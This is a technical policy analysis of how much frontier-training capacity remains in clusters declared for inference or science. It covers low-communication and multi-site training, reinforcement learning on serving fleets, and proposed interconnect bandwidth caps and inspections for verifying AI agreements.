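The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups in different parts of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), gives the link speed as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as with all eight groups in one data center, because each exchange took no longer than one training step. Conventional training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange more bandwidth.

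Working in separate groups can also improve goodput, because a failure stops only one group. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, goodput was 88% with eight groups. It was 58% for a conventional run that could shrink to work around failures, and 27% for one that could not. The simulated chips failed about six times as often as Meta's GPUs did in the Llama 3 run. As a rule of thumb, a system with eight groups has the same goodput as a conventional system an eighth of its size.

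Groups can come and go on a schedule, as DeepSeek's servers do when they switch from serving to training at night. The Google team tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model. Four groups trained throughout, and up to twelve more joined for part of the run. With all twelve, training took 62% as long as with the four groups alone, and the model was about equally good. A conventional run with the same extra chips was slower, at 80%, because it had to stop and reorganize whenever the number of chips changed.

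These tests suggest that splitting a training run across a few clusters, joined by links of a few gigabits per second, reduces efficiency by a factor of about 1.05 to 1.3 compared with using the same chips in one cluster. The lower end applies if the software overlaps communication with computation. Better goodput could offset some of the penalty in a very large run. The range assumes that each cluster is efficient by itself. It also assumes that a frontier model would learn as much per token as the smaller models in these tests did, which no published comparison has tested.

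### Joining sites with fast fiber

A company that can build its own network doesn't need to change the training method. Epoch AI tested this by designing a conventional pretraining run that would draw 10 gigawatts. Few places in the United States could supply a single site of that size, so the design spreads 3.7 million GPUs over 23 sites from Illinois to Georgia, next to gas power plants with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network connects the sites in a ring.

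The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. This requires about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which would take 100 days at 30% model FLOP utilization (MFU). With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has 1.8 million steps, each lasting just under 5 seconds. To keep the delay below 5% of each step, the sites must exchange gradients within 250 milliseconds.

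Distance takes little of that time. Light in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network. Bandwidth matters much more. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 million gigabits. Epoch AI therefore specifies links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighboring sites, so that the exchange can finish in about 220 milliseconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

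The network would still be cheap compared with the data centers and GPU racks. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for fiber and installation and $120 million for switches. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the GPU racks would cost another $150 billion.

On these figures, distance adds at most 5% to the penalty, but the design assumes that each site works well internally. If its 3.7 million GPUs failed as often as those in the Llama 3 run, a failure would interrupt training about every 50 seconds, so the software would have to drop faulty replicas and keep training, as Meta's does. A single 10-gigawatt campus would have the same problem.

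Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros were more pessimistic about distance in their SemiAnalysis report *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024). They put the round trip between the American coasts at 43 milliseconds and considered that delay hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Epoch AI's calculation is more convincing for data parallelism, because 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a 5-second step. The delay would make tensor parallelism impractical, because it requires exchanging data in every layer.

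Companies have already trained models this way over shorter distances. According to Patel and colleagues, Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers. They also expected four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska to form a one-gigawatt training cluster by 2026. Three of the campuses are about 15 miles apart, and the fourth is about 50 miles away. Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has said it is building a wide-area network for training across distant regions of its Azure cloud. These disclosures don't include MFU or goodput figures to compare with a single cluster.

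Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get the power, since more sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail. An operator with several declared clusters, by contrast, already has the chips and the power, and would need far less than 6 petabits per second to train a model of today's size. In the example with ten clusters, the 8 terabits per second for conventional training would be enough if the exchange took up the whole step. Finishing the exchange quickly would require several times that bandwidth.

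### Federated training at the national laboratories

American nuclear weapons laboratories already train models across several supercomputers because much of their data is classified or otherwise restricted and can't leave the laboratory that holds it. They use federated training, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result. DiLoCo grew out of the same family of methods.

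*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026) describes a system that connects machines at Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. Livermore's machines use AMD chips, and those at the other two laboratories use Nvidia H100s. The team tested the system by further training versions of Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on scientific papers published after Meta had collected its data. The laboratories have since installed the system on larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on their own restricted data.

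The tests continued training existing models rather than pretraining new ones. The scaling results are also modest. Training speed for the 8-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32, but this was within each machine, not across the three sites. At four chips per node, 32 nodes would have 0.3% as many chips as El Capitan.

The method probably doesn't need to start from a finished model, since Douillard and colleagues found in 2023 that DiLoCo did almost as well from random weights. Pretraining differs mainly in requiring far more computing. Suppose Aurora, El Capitan and Frontier each trained a replica of Llama 3 405B at the speeds estimated earlier. Together they could perform all of the model's training operations in 15 to 19 days, not counting any time added by slow links, compared with four to six weeks on El Capitan alone. If the machines synchronized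 every 100 steps (H = 100), sent 4-bit values and each used Meta's batch size, a link slower than 10 gigabits per second would be enough for each.

Kotevska and colleagues' experience suggests that the links would be easier to handle than other parts of the work. Their first bottleneck was memory on the shared login nodes that combined the results, where each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 130 GB. They solved it by compressing the weights and streaming them from files. Waiting for time on the machines was a more persistent problem. In a separate project, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model across Aurora, Frontier and two other supercomputers, using more than 1,700 GPUs from three manufacturers. This worked well when 64 nodes were reserved on each machine at the same time, but when the jobs had to join each machine's normal queue, the delays were unpredictable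 and could last longer than the training.

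## Reinforcement learning on serving hardware

Low-communication training reduces traffic, but every group of accelerators still has to compute gradients. In reinforcement learning, most accelerators can instead run the current model to produce attempts at tasks, much as a serving fleet answers users, while a smaller group computes gradients from the results and updates the model. Developers use this method in post-training, the stage after pretraining, mainly to improve models at reasoning, programming and using software tools. A cluster declared for inference could therefore perform much of the computation needed to improve a model.

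### The training loop

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of reinforcement learning into four stages. The model first generates several attempts, called rollouts, at each task (such as a math problem or a software bug) in a batch. A program or another model then scores every attempt, for example by checking the answer or running tests. A group of accelerators called the trainer uses the scores to update the model's weights. Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the accelerators that generate attempts.

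Most open models turn scores into updates with some variant of a method called GRPO, according to Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0. Each success then has an advantage A of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

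Generating attempts closely resembles serving. It uses the same software, such as vLLM, and the replicas don't need to exchange data with each other. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth usually limits its speed, as it does in most serving systems. But no user is waiting for a particular answer, so the operator can arrange the work to finish the whole batch quickly. The system must also record the probability the model assigned to each token, because the trainer needs them.

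The update resembles pretraining. The trainer runs forward and backward passes, combines gradients and holds a full training state, so it may need several racks for a model that one rack can serve.

Scoring often needs many ordinary processors too. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes training a coding model in virtual machines that imitate a developer's computer. Cursor can run hundreds of thousands of these machines in one cluster. It uses the same platform for its commercial coding agents, so a verifier couldn't tell from the presence of such machines whether a model was training or serving customers.

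### Learning from slightly old weights

In the simplest design, the trainer waits for the last attempt in a batch, and the accelerators generating the attempts then wait for new weights. This wastes time because attempts vary so much in length. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that three-quarters of attempts finished within 30% of the time the whole batch took.

Asynchronous designs let both sides keep working. The accelerators begin new attempts before the latest update arrives, so the trainer learns from the output of a slightly older model. To correct for the difference, it calculates a ratio for each token:

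ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that generated it

The trainer multiplies the token's contribution to the update by this ratio and limits or ignores extreme values. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) ignored tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5. It also let the model switch to new weights in the middle of an attempt, and discarded any attempt written by more than eight versions of the model. Without these switches, each round took more than twice as long.

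Before training its 32-billion-parameter model, the *INTELLECT-2* team tested the effect of old weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Scores improved as fast with weights up to four steps old as in synchronous training. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16 steps in some runs, but they warn that the model learns less well from attempts generated with weights that are too old.

### How much of the work is generation

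Generation's share of the time depends mainly on the length of the attempts. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a math model when attempts were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* reports that it took 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens, and Gao and colleagues measured over 70% of the time for tasks with several rounds of interaction. Gholipour and colleagues found lower shares with the shorter answers typical of a commercial service, at 49% in their basic test and 58% with longer reasoning.

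Those measurements mostly come from synchronous training, in which the two stages take turns. Asynchronous runs assign separate GPUs to each stage, so the split of GPUs gives another estimate. The table uses the INTELLECT-3 run and four tests by Chen and colleagues. The last column leaves out the time the training GPUs spent waiting and assumes the generating GPUs were always busy.

| Run | GPUs generating | GPUs updating | Trainer's waiting time | Generation's share of busy GPU-time |
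|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3, 106 billion parameters | 352 | 128 | not reported | at least 73% |
| Qwen3-235B, long answers | 192 | 64 | 30% | 81% |
| GLM-5, frequent tool use | 128 | 128 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B, interrupted attempts resumed later | 64 | 32 | 60% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B on GB300s, later stages | 24 | 48 | 30–60% | 42–56% |

Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the trainer used every token once, training would account for three-quarters of the operations. Generation still takes more GPU-time than training because it uses the chips' arithmetic units poorly and because developers discard many attempts. In the first Qwen3 test, Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of attempts, mostly because they had launched extra ones to avoid waiting for the slowest.

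The *INTELLECT-2* report puts the compute for generation at about 4.5 times the compute for updates. If that ratio counted operations, the model would have had to generate more than 13 tokens for each token the trainer used. The ratio more likely compares the capacity of the chips assigned to each task.

A serving fleet should generate text with almost no efficiency penalty, since it was built for that work. If generation takes 80% of the GPU-time on a purpose-built cluster, and the fleet is half as efficient at updates, the whole job needs only 1.2 times as many GPU-hours on the fleet. Even chips with little arithmetic power are useful for generation. In the reinforcement learning tests described earlier, for example, the H20 generated text at a much lower cost per token than the H800.

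Google designed the TPU 8i partly for reinforcement learning. Gupta and Mugazambi call it "optimized for post-training and high-concurrency reasoning". They say that its Collectives Acceleration Engine, which quickly combines results from the chip's cores, addresses a bottleneck in generating tokens. An operator could therefore declare a cluster of 8i chips to be for inference and use it for reinforcement learning.

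### The share of a frontier model's training

Leading developers rarely publish how they divide training compute, so the share that goes to reinforcement learning in frontier models in late 2026 is uncertain. The share was once small. In 2024, extending DeepSeek-V3 to longer texts and all its post-training together took 4% of its reported GPU-hours.

INTELLECT-3 suggests that the share can now be much larger. Prime Intellect used 512 H200s for two months on post-training and related experiments, or up to 740,000 GPU-hours. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 12 billion active parameters. If Z.ai pretrained that model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, pretraining would have taken about 760,000 GPU-hours on similar chips at 40% MFU, about the same as post-training. The post-training figure includes supervised fine-tuning,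 in which a model learns from finished examples, so reinforcement learning's own share was lower. Larger models may also divide their compute differently.

### Runs on scattered and serving hardware

INTELLECT-2 is an early public example of generating attempts on scattered hardware. Prime Intellect further trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on math and programming. Volunteers around the world generated attempts on GPUs of different types, while a central cluster computed the updates. The new weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the volunteers, so their attempts always came from a model at least two steps old. The central cluster still spent little time waiting.

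The improvement was small. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 66.1% to 67.8%. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The team attributes the small size of the gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ had already received. The run is good evidence that scattered generation works, but it gives little indication of how far it can improve a model.

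Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster with a fast InfiniBand network, so that run doesn't test scattered hardware. In June 2026, Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reported training GLM-5, a much larger model, on software tasks with 224 H200s. Each step included 256 attempts of up to 131,000 tokens and took under five minutes. These results show how fast the training ran, but not whether it made the model more capable.

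Cursor used commercial serving hardware to train a stronger model from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Fireworks, which sells inference, provided clusters in the United States and Europe to generate attempts, and Cursor ran the trainer separately. Several services outside the trainer failed partly or completely during the run, but training continued.

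Gao and colleagues generated attempts on GPUs that were serving other models at the same time. Serving fleets often have spare capacity because operators size them for peak demand. When the team replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s, the GPUs used on average only 18.9% of their computing capacity and 14.3% of their memory. Their system gives users' requests priority and uses the remaining capacity for reinforcement learning. It borrowed up to 64 GPUs from a separate serving cluster to help train models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and response times for the simulated users stayed within their targets.

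These models were small and the user traffic was replayed, so a commercial fleet running larger models might have less capacity to spare. But the experiment weakens the assumption that a cluster has one purpose at a time. A declaration that those GPUs served users would have been true, but it would have left out their use for reinforcement learning.

### Why the model must first be pretrained

Each run described here started from a pretrained model, so these runs do not show that a serving fleet can produce a frontier model by itself. Reinforcement learning depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally. A model with random weights would almost never write a working program, so nearly every attempt would receive the same score and there would be nothing to learn from.

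The quality of that model matters too. Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also scored higher after it. Three versions of one fairly small model are limited evidence, but Cursor relied on the same approach for Composer 2. It pretrained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of code before starting reinforcement learning, and this extra pretraining needed training hardware.

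### How much reinforcement learning adds

Composer 2's results suggest that post-training can bring an open model close to the frontier in one field. The table gives percentage scores from Cursor's own tests in March 2026.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

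The comparison probably overstates the contribution of reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't separate that contribution from the effect of the extra pretraining, and it built CursorBench from its own engineers' work, which resembles the tasks it trained the model on. Kimi K2.5's developers, using their own setup, report that it scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2. An independent ranking of the next version, Composer 2.5, gives stronger support. Cursor trained it with the same recipe, and it placed third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

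INTELLECT-3 outscored GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model, on math and coding. It scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 84.6% for GLM-4.5-Air, and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5%. On difficult science questions the two were nearly equal, at 74.4% and 73.3%. Some of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so INTELLECT-3 also drew on the capabilities of a second pretrained model.

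Some AI developers expect reinforcement learning to keep making models more capable. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that it scales as pretraining once did, with performance rising steadily each time training length is multiplied. Senghaas and colleagues report that INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when they stopped training it.

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has. In Cursor's summary of this view, the trained model chooses its successful solutions more often but can't solve many more problems. Researchers test this by giving the model K attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the average score should rise while this best-of-K score changes little.

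In Cursor's run, both scores rose. Cursor concludes that the model learned to reach new solutions, but whether the scores support this depends on K, the number of attempts per problem. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 20% per attempt. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 15% to 83%, even though the original model could already solve the problem. Distinguishing problems the original model rarely solves from those it cannot solve requires a large K.

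For a verifier, making a rare ability reliable can matter as much as creating a new one, because a model that succeeds on the first attempt is far more useful than one that succeeds once in fifty. How long the gains could continue after a halt to pretraining depends on which side of the disagreement is right. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, the halt would eventually limit what serving fleets could achieve, but if it adds new ones, the fleets could keep improving existing models.

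Such models are easy to find. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are open, and an inference cluster already holds the weights of any model it serves. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that limits designed for pretraining traffic may not restrict reinforcement learning.

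## Bandwidth caps that would hold a cluster to inference

Most of the clusters described so far have networks that can carry far more data than serving requires, and this spare capacity makes them useful for pretraining. An interconnect cap would remove that capacity by enforcing a limit on the data rate between groups of accelerators, which these proposals call pods. A pod may be one rack or several ordinary servers. It would keep its fast internal links, so it could still serve a model, but it could exchange very little data with other pods.

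### From the fixed set to capped pods

The idea of capping bandwidth began as a possible exemption from export controls. In the October 2023 rule that dropped the link threshold for chips sold to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining exempt chips into large training clusters. Its example was a product containing up to 256 accelerators, whose connection to the outside was capped at 1 GB per second in at least one direction. The chips would identify each other by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamperproof hardware. Buyers could still train small and medium-sized models on such a product.

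Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed this approach in 2024 and called it a "fixed set". According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one of their aims was to keep large numbers of consumer chips from "being aggregated into a supercomputer". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a more flexible version, in which a regulator can change how many other chips each chip may communicate with. It also lists basic open questions, including how large a pod should be, how low to set the external limit, and how to replace a broken chip securely.

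No chip on sale enforces a bandwidth cap that would restrict a cluster to inference. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates limits built into chips as speculative but considers external limits on cluster size achievable in the near term.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes an external bandwidth limit that operators could add to existing clusters. Each pod would connect to the rest of the data center through equipment with a physical switch that allows either normal speeds, such as 400 gigabits per second, or only about 1 megabit per second. The limit is meant to make a large training run take about 100 times as long as it would on the same chips with a fast network. This should deter most attempts, although training would still be possible.

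### Where the limit of 1 megabit comes from

Scher and Thiergart base their figures on Llama 3 405B and use a pod size of 128 GPUs, the number Meta used per replica to train that model. In ordinary training, each pod would send about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds and receive the same amount, which is 131 GB per second in each direction. A pod serving the same model would take in about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

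Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange results 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB per second. A cap of about 131 KB per second would slow such a run by a factor of 100, and they suggest 125 KB (1 megabit) per second. That is only about 1.5 times the bandwidth they estimate serving needs.

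They also check pipeline parallelism. If a developer spread a very deep, narrow model over 128 pods, a 1-megabit link could carry the activations for 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama 3's training cluster, which had the same number of GPUs, processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

Serving has since become much faster, and the small margin between the bandwidth it needs and the cap has disappeared. DeepSeek's fleet averaged about 3,900 input tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would need 8.4 megabits per second for its input alone, eight times the cap. Scher and Thiergart think text could be compressed to less than 1 bit per token, which might solve this. They describe their numbers as illustrative and expect any real limit to change over time.

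### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors can verify a cap without access to the model's weights, code or training data, which is the cap's main attraction for companies and governments with secrets to protect. They would still need access to the building. Scher and Thiergart call for random inspections, security cameras that would show any change to the cabling, and monitoring of the supply chain for network equipment. Inspectors would also have to confirm that pods have no undeclared means of communication. A connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for a pod to take part in training, so the proposal includes enclosures that block radio signals.

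Scher and Thiergart rate the approach as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop. An operator could restore the fast network by changing equipment, which makes a cap easier for a government to accept but also easier to abandon. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering with a few devices might defeat a limit on a whole cluster. Finding most of the links in order would therefore give inspectors little assurance.

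Network taps are a more thorough alternative to bandwidth caps. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes how a tap copies traffic without interrupting it and records a digital fingerprint of the contents, which a verifier can later compare with the work the operator declared. Cankaya estimates that tapping a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center, while tapping the much heavier traffic inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. Checking the contents may also require rerunning samples of the work on a second cluster that both sides trust, which a cap doesn't need because it restricts only how much data passes.

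### The prototype on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the first detailed test of the idea on AI hardware in July 2026. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, and installed software that recorded how much data passed between them. For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. For inference, they ran Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and models that generate images and video.

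| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Text inference, first comparison | about 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Training, first comparison | about 1 GB/s on average |
| Training, later runs | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | peaks of 150–200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |

In the first comparison, training sent about 100,000 times as much data as inference. That gap depends on the setup. The servers handled few requests (one every two seconds in the later tests), while a commercial fleet would keep its GPUs busy. The training software also split the weights between the two servers and fetched them over the network at every step, which creates more traffic than exchanging only gradients.

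Sarbakysh and Moskvin also trained with DiLoCo, to imitate deliberate evasion. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring system still flagged the run because each exchange far exceeded the system's alarm threshold of 1 MB per second. A second alarm would have gone off at 2 GB in an hour.

An alarm only helps if somebody acts on it, but the same limit would slow the run directly if the network enforced it. At 2 GB per second, sending 10 TB takes about an hour and a half. At 1 MB per second, it would take almost four months, but DiLoCo's 100 GB would take only 28 hours. An enforced limit would therefore slow the ordinary run by a factor of about 2,000 and the DiLoCo run by a factor of about 20. Sarbakysh and Moskvin dismiss the option of training for longer because reasonable limits would slow training by something like 100 times. In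 their own experiment, the slowdown would be at least that large for ordinary training but not for DiLoCo.

The prototype has acknowledged limits. The monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its reports. Loading a model exceeds the threshold even when the model is only for serving. The experiment used a basic version of DiLoCo, without the compression that later versions add, and did not test reinforcement learning. Its four GPUs also can't reproduce the traffic of a commercial fleet, where a single model may occupy dozens. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about where to set the limit, but good evidence that operators can measure and limit this traffic with little work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that installing simple monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks.

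### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, published a design in 2026 for much larger clusters. Each pod is one rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, and a device on its outside connection limits traffic to 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid based this limit on the heaviest legitimate traffic it expects. It estimates that a busy rack needs 5 to 6 MB per second for text, including protocol overhead, and 30 to 60 MB per second for requests with many images.

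The design also includes a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods cannot contact one another directly. This is meant to stop operators from training a model too large for one pod. In such a training run, each pod would hold only some of the model's layers and would need to send its activations to the pods with the next layers, but the router would usually deliver them to the wrong pod.

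Lucid's main claim concerns a model with 60 trillion parameters, which it takes to be ten times the size of the current frontier. Training it under these restrictions would require at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as on an unrestricted cluster. Lucid assumes an economical training state of 8 bytes per parameter, or 480 TB in total. A rack has about 30.5 TB of fast memory, including the memory attached to its processors, so one copy of the model takes 16 racks. The penalty is then

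(R × 2(S − 1) × b) / (f × β)

where

- R is the number of tokens per second a rack could train on without the cap (12,000);
- S is the number of racks that share the model (16), so that each token's data crosses 15 boundaries forward and 15 back;
- b is the data sent per token at each crossing (about 8 KB, after fourfold compression);
- f is the chance that the router picks a rack with the right layers (1 in 16); and
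- β is the cap (125 MB per second).

These values give a penalty of about 370. Without the router, f would be 1 and the penalty would be about 24, so most of the claimed protection comes from the random routing. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors rather than operators decide which racks each router serves, and that they reshuffle the assignments regularly.

This AI-generated analysis assumes a rate of 12,000 tokens per second, which looks too high. That rate implies that each GPU performs 4,000 trillion operations per second, but Nvidia reports 1,048 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 on the same chip. The analysis seems to take 40% of a peak speed that the GB200 reaches only when half of a model's weights are zero. With Nvidia's measured speed, the penalty falls from about 370 to about 100, so 350 is not a safe lower bound.

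The correction doesn't make the run faster under the cap, because the network limits the training speed. By Lucid's figures, 720,000 GPUs would still take about four years to train the model on 40 trillion tokens. But Lucid published the design before building or testing any of it, while its engineers were still working on a first version.

The claim does not cover smaller models. The 671-billion-parameter example fits in one rack, where the cap does not affect training. At the speed Nvidia reports, a single rack could train such a model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V3, in about 17 months.

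### The 671-billion-parameter example under a cap

To finish sooner, an operator would have to use many racks, and the cap would limit how fast they could exchange gradients. In an ordinary ring all-reduce, each rack sends 2.7 TB per step. At 1 gigabit per second, this takes about 21,500 seconds, compared with 10 seconds of computation, so training would be about 2,100 times slower. If the racks instead sent their gradients to an uncapped central server, as Scher and Thiergart assume, sending and receiving could overlap. The slowdown would then be about half as large, which would still rule out ordinary training across racks.

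A bandwidth cap is much less effective against low-communication training. Exchanging 4-bit values every 100 steps, as in Google's published experiments, cuts the traffic by a factor of 400. The next table shows the slowdown under different caps, assuming communication overlaps fully with computation. The last column compares each cap with the 11.5 megabits per second that a busy rack needs to serve text, based on Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU.

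| Cap per 72-GPU rack | Slowdown, ordinary training | Slowdown, low-communication training | Cap divided by text-serving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 2,100 | 5 | 87 |
| 100 Mb/s | 21,000 | 54 | 9 |
| 10 Mb/s | 210,000 | 540 | 0.9 |
| 1 Mb/s | 2.1 million | 5,400 | 0.09 |

Ansari notes that no published quantitative analysis shows which thresholds would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate computing. For this example, Scher and Thiergart's goal of a 100-fold slowdown would require a cap of about 54 megabits per second or less. Serving text needs at least 11.5 megabits per second, or about 35 with the threefold allowance for overhead that Lucid uses. A workable cap therefore exists only in a narrow range, which better compression could eliminate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the likely near-term benefits of caps as modest and, for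 this reason, questions their long-term value.

The fivefold slowdown at 1 gigabit per second is probably too optimistic for a large run. A cluster of 50,000 GPUs would have 694 racks, each training its own copy of the model. None of the low-communication experiments described earlier used more than 64 groups, and at 64 extra groups brought very little improvement. A cap around each rack slows every exchange and also forces the developer to divide the work among far more groups than anyone has shown to be efficient. A cap around a whole building would only slow the exchanges.

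### What a cap costs honest operators

The equipment should be cheap, since Scher and Thiergart, like Lucid, expect to adapt existing network hardware. The larger costs come from a cap's interference with normal serving.

The most obvious problem with these caps is that they slow the loading of a model. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3 405B would take 75 days. They suggest allowing high speeds occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that operators first place the weights on a server the verifier trusts, which would check them before sending them on. At 1 byte per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model would load in about an hour and a half under Lucid's looser cap, but a 6-trillion-parameter model would take 13 hours. An operator would face the same delay whenever a repaired rack needed its weights again.

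Lucid's random routing would also make caching less useful. DeepSeek avoided recomputing 56% of its input tokens by retrieving stored results, many of them from earlier turns in the same conversation. With random routing among 100 or more pods, the next request in a conversation would rarely reach the pod that held those results. Fetching them from shared storage wouldn't help much, because at 70 KB per token, a 1-gigabit link could deliver stored results for only about 1,800 tokens per second to an entire rack. Without its cache, DeepSeek would have to process about 2.3 times as many input tokens.

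None of the proposed caps would allow the expert traffic between servers in DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode units, so each unit would have to fit inside one pod. Scher and Thiergart's pods hold only 128 GPUs, so DeepSeek would have to rearrange its system. Larger pods would avoid this, but they would also increase the number of GPUs that could train together.

AI agents are another difficulty because they search the web, run programs and call other services while they work. Under Lucid's design, these tools would have to run outside the pod, and each result would return as a new request through the random router. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement for model developers, though its initial analysis suggests that most could comply with modest changes to their software. Engineers could also no longer debug programs or install software directly on the machines.

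Images need more bandwidth than text. Lucid estimates that image-heavy requests need 240 to 480 megabits per second per rack, well above the 54 megabits that would slow low-communication training 100-fold in the example. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods for text and more closely supervising the few that handle images or video.

Finally, a cap would prevent operators from switching machines between serving and training as demand changes, which DeepSeek does at night. Under a permanent cap, idle GPUs could still do work that fits inside one pod, but any larger job would need a separate cluster or the verifier's permission to turn the fast network back on.

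## How much training capacity a declared purpose leaves

An interconnect cap supports a declared purpose with more than the operator's word. An operator's claim that a cluster is for inference or science may be based on a statement of use, the way the machine is built, or a limit that an outside party enforces. The same claim can rule out very different amounts of training depending on which of these supports it.

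Declaring a purpose for a cluster does not limit what its hardware can do. DeepSeek's serving fleet had the same kind of network as the cluster that trained V3, and DeepSeek moved servers to research and training every night. A verifier can still check whether the declared use is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests such checks, with the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The check would be weaker for a national laboratory, where huge simulations are routine.

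Hardware design rules out frontier pretraining only in extreme cases, such as Groq's LPUs, which have too little memory. Most of the other hardware described so far has an efficiency penalty between 1 and 3. An enforced limit can raise the penalty to 100 or far more for ordinary training across racks, although low-communication training could reduce it to about 5 under the loosest proposed cap.

### The capacity formula

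The penalty alone doesn't tell a verifier how long a forbidden run would take, because that also depends on the size of the cluster:

time = (C × P) / (n × u)

Here C is the number of operations the run requires, P is the efficiency penalty, n is the number of chips diverted to training, and u is the number of useful operations per second each chip would deliver in a cluster built for pretraining.

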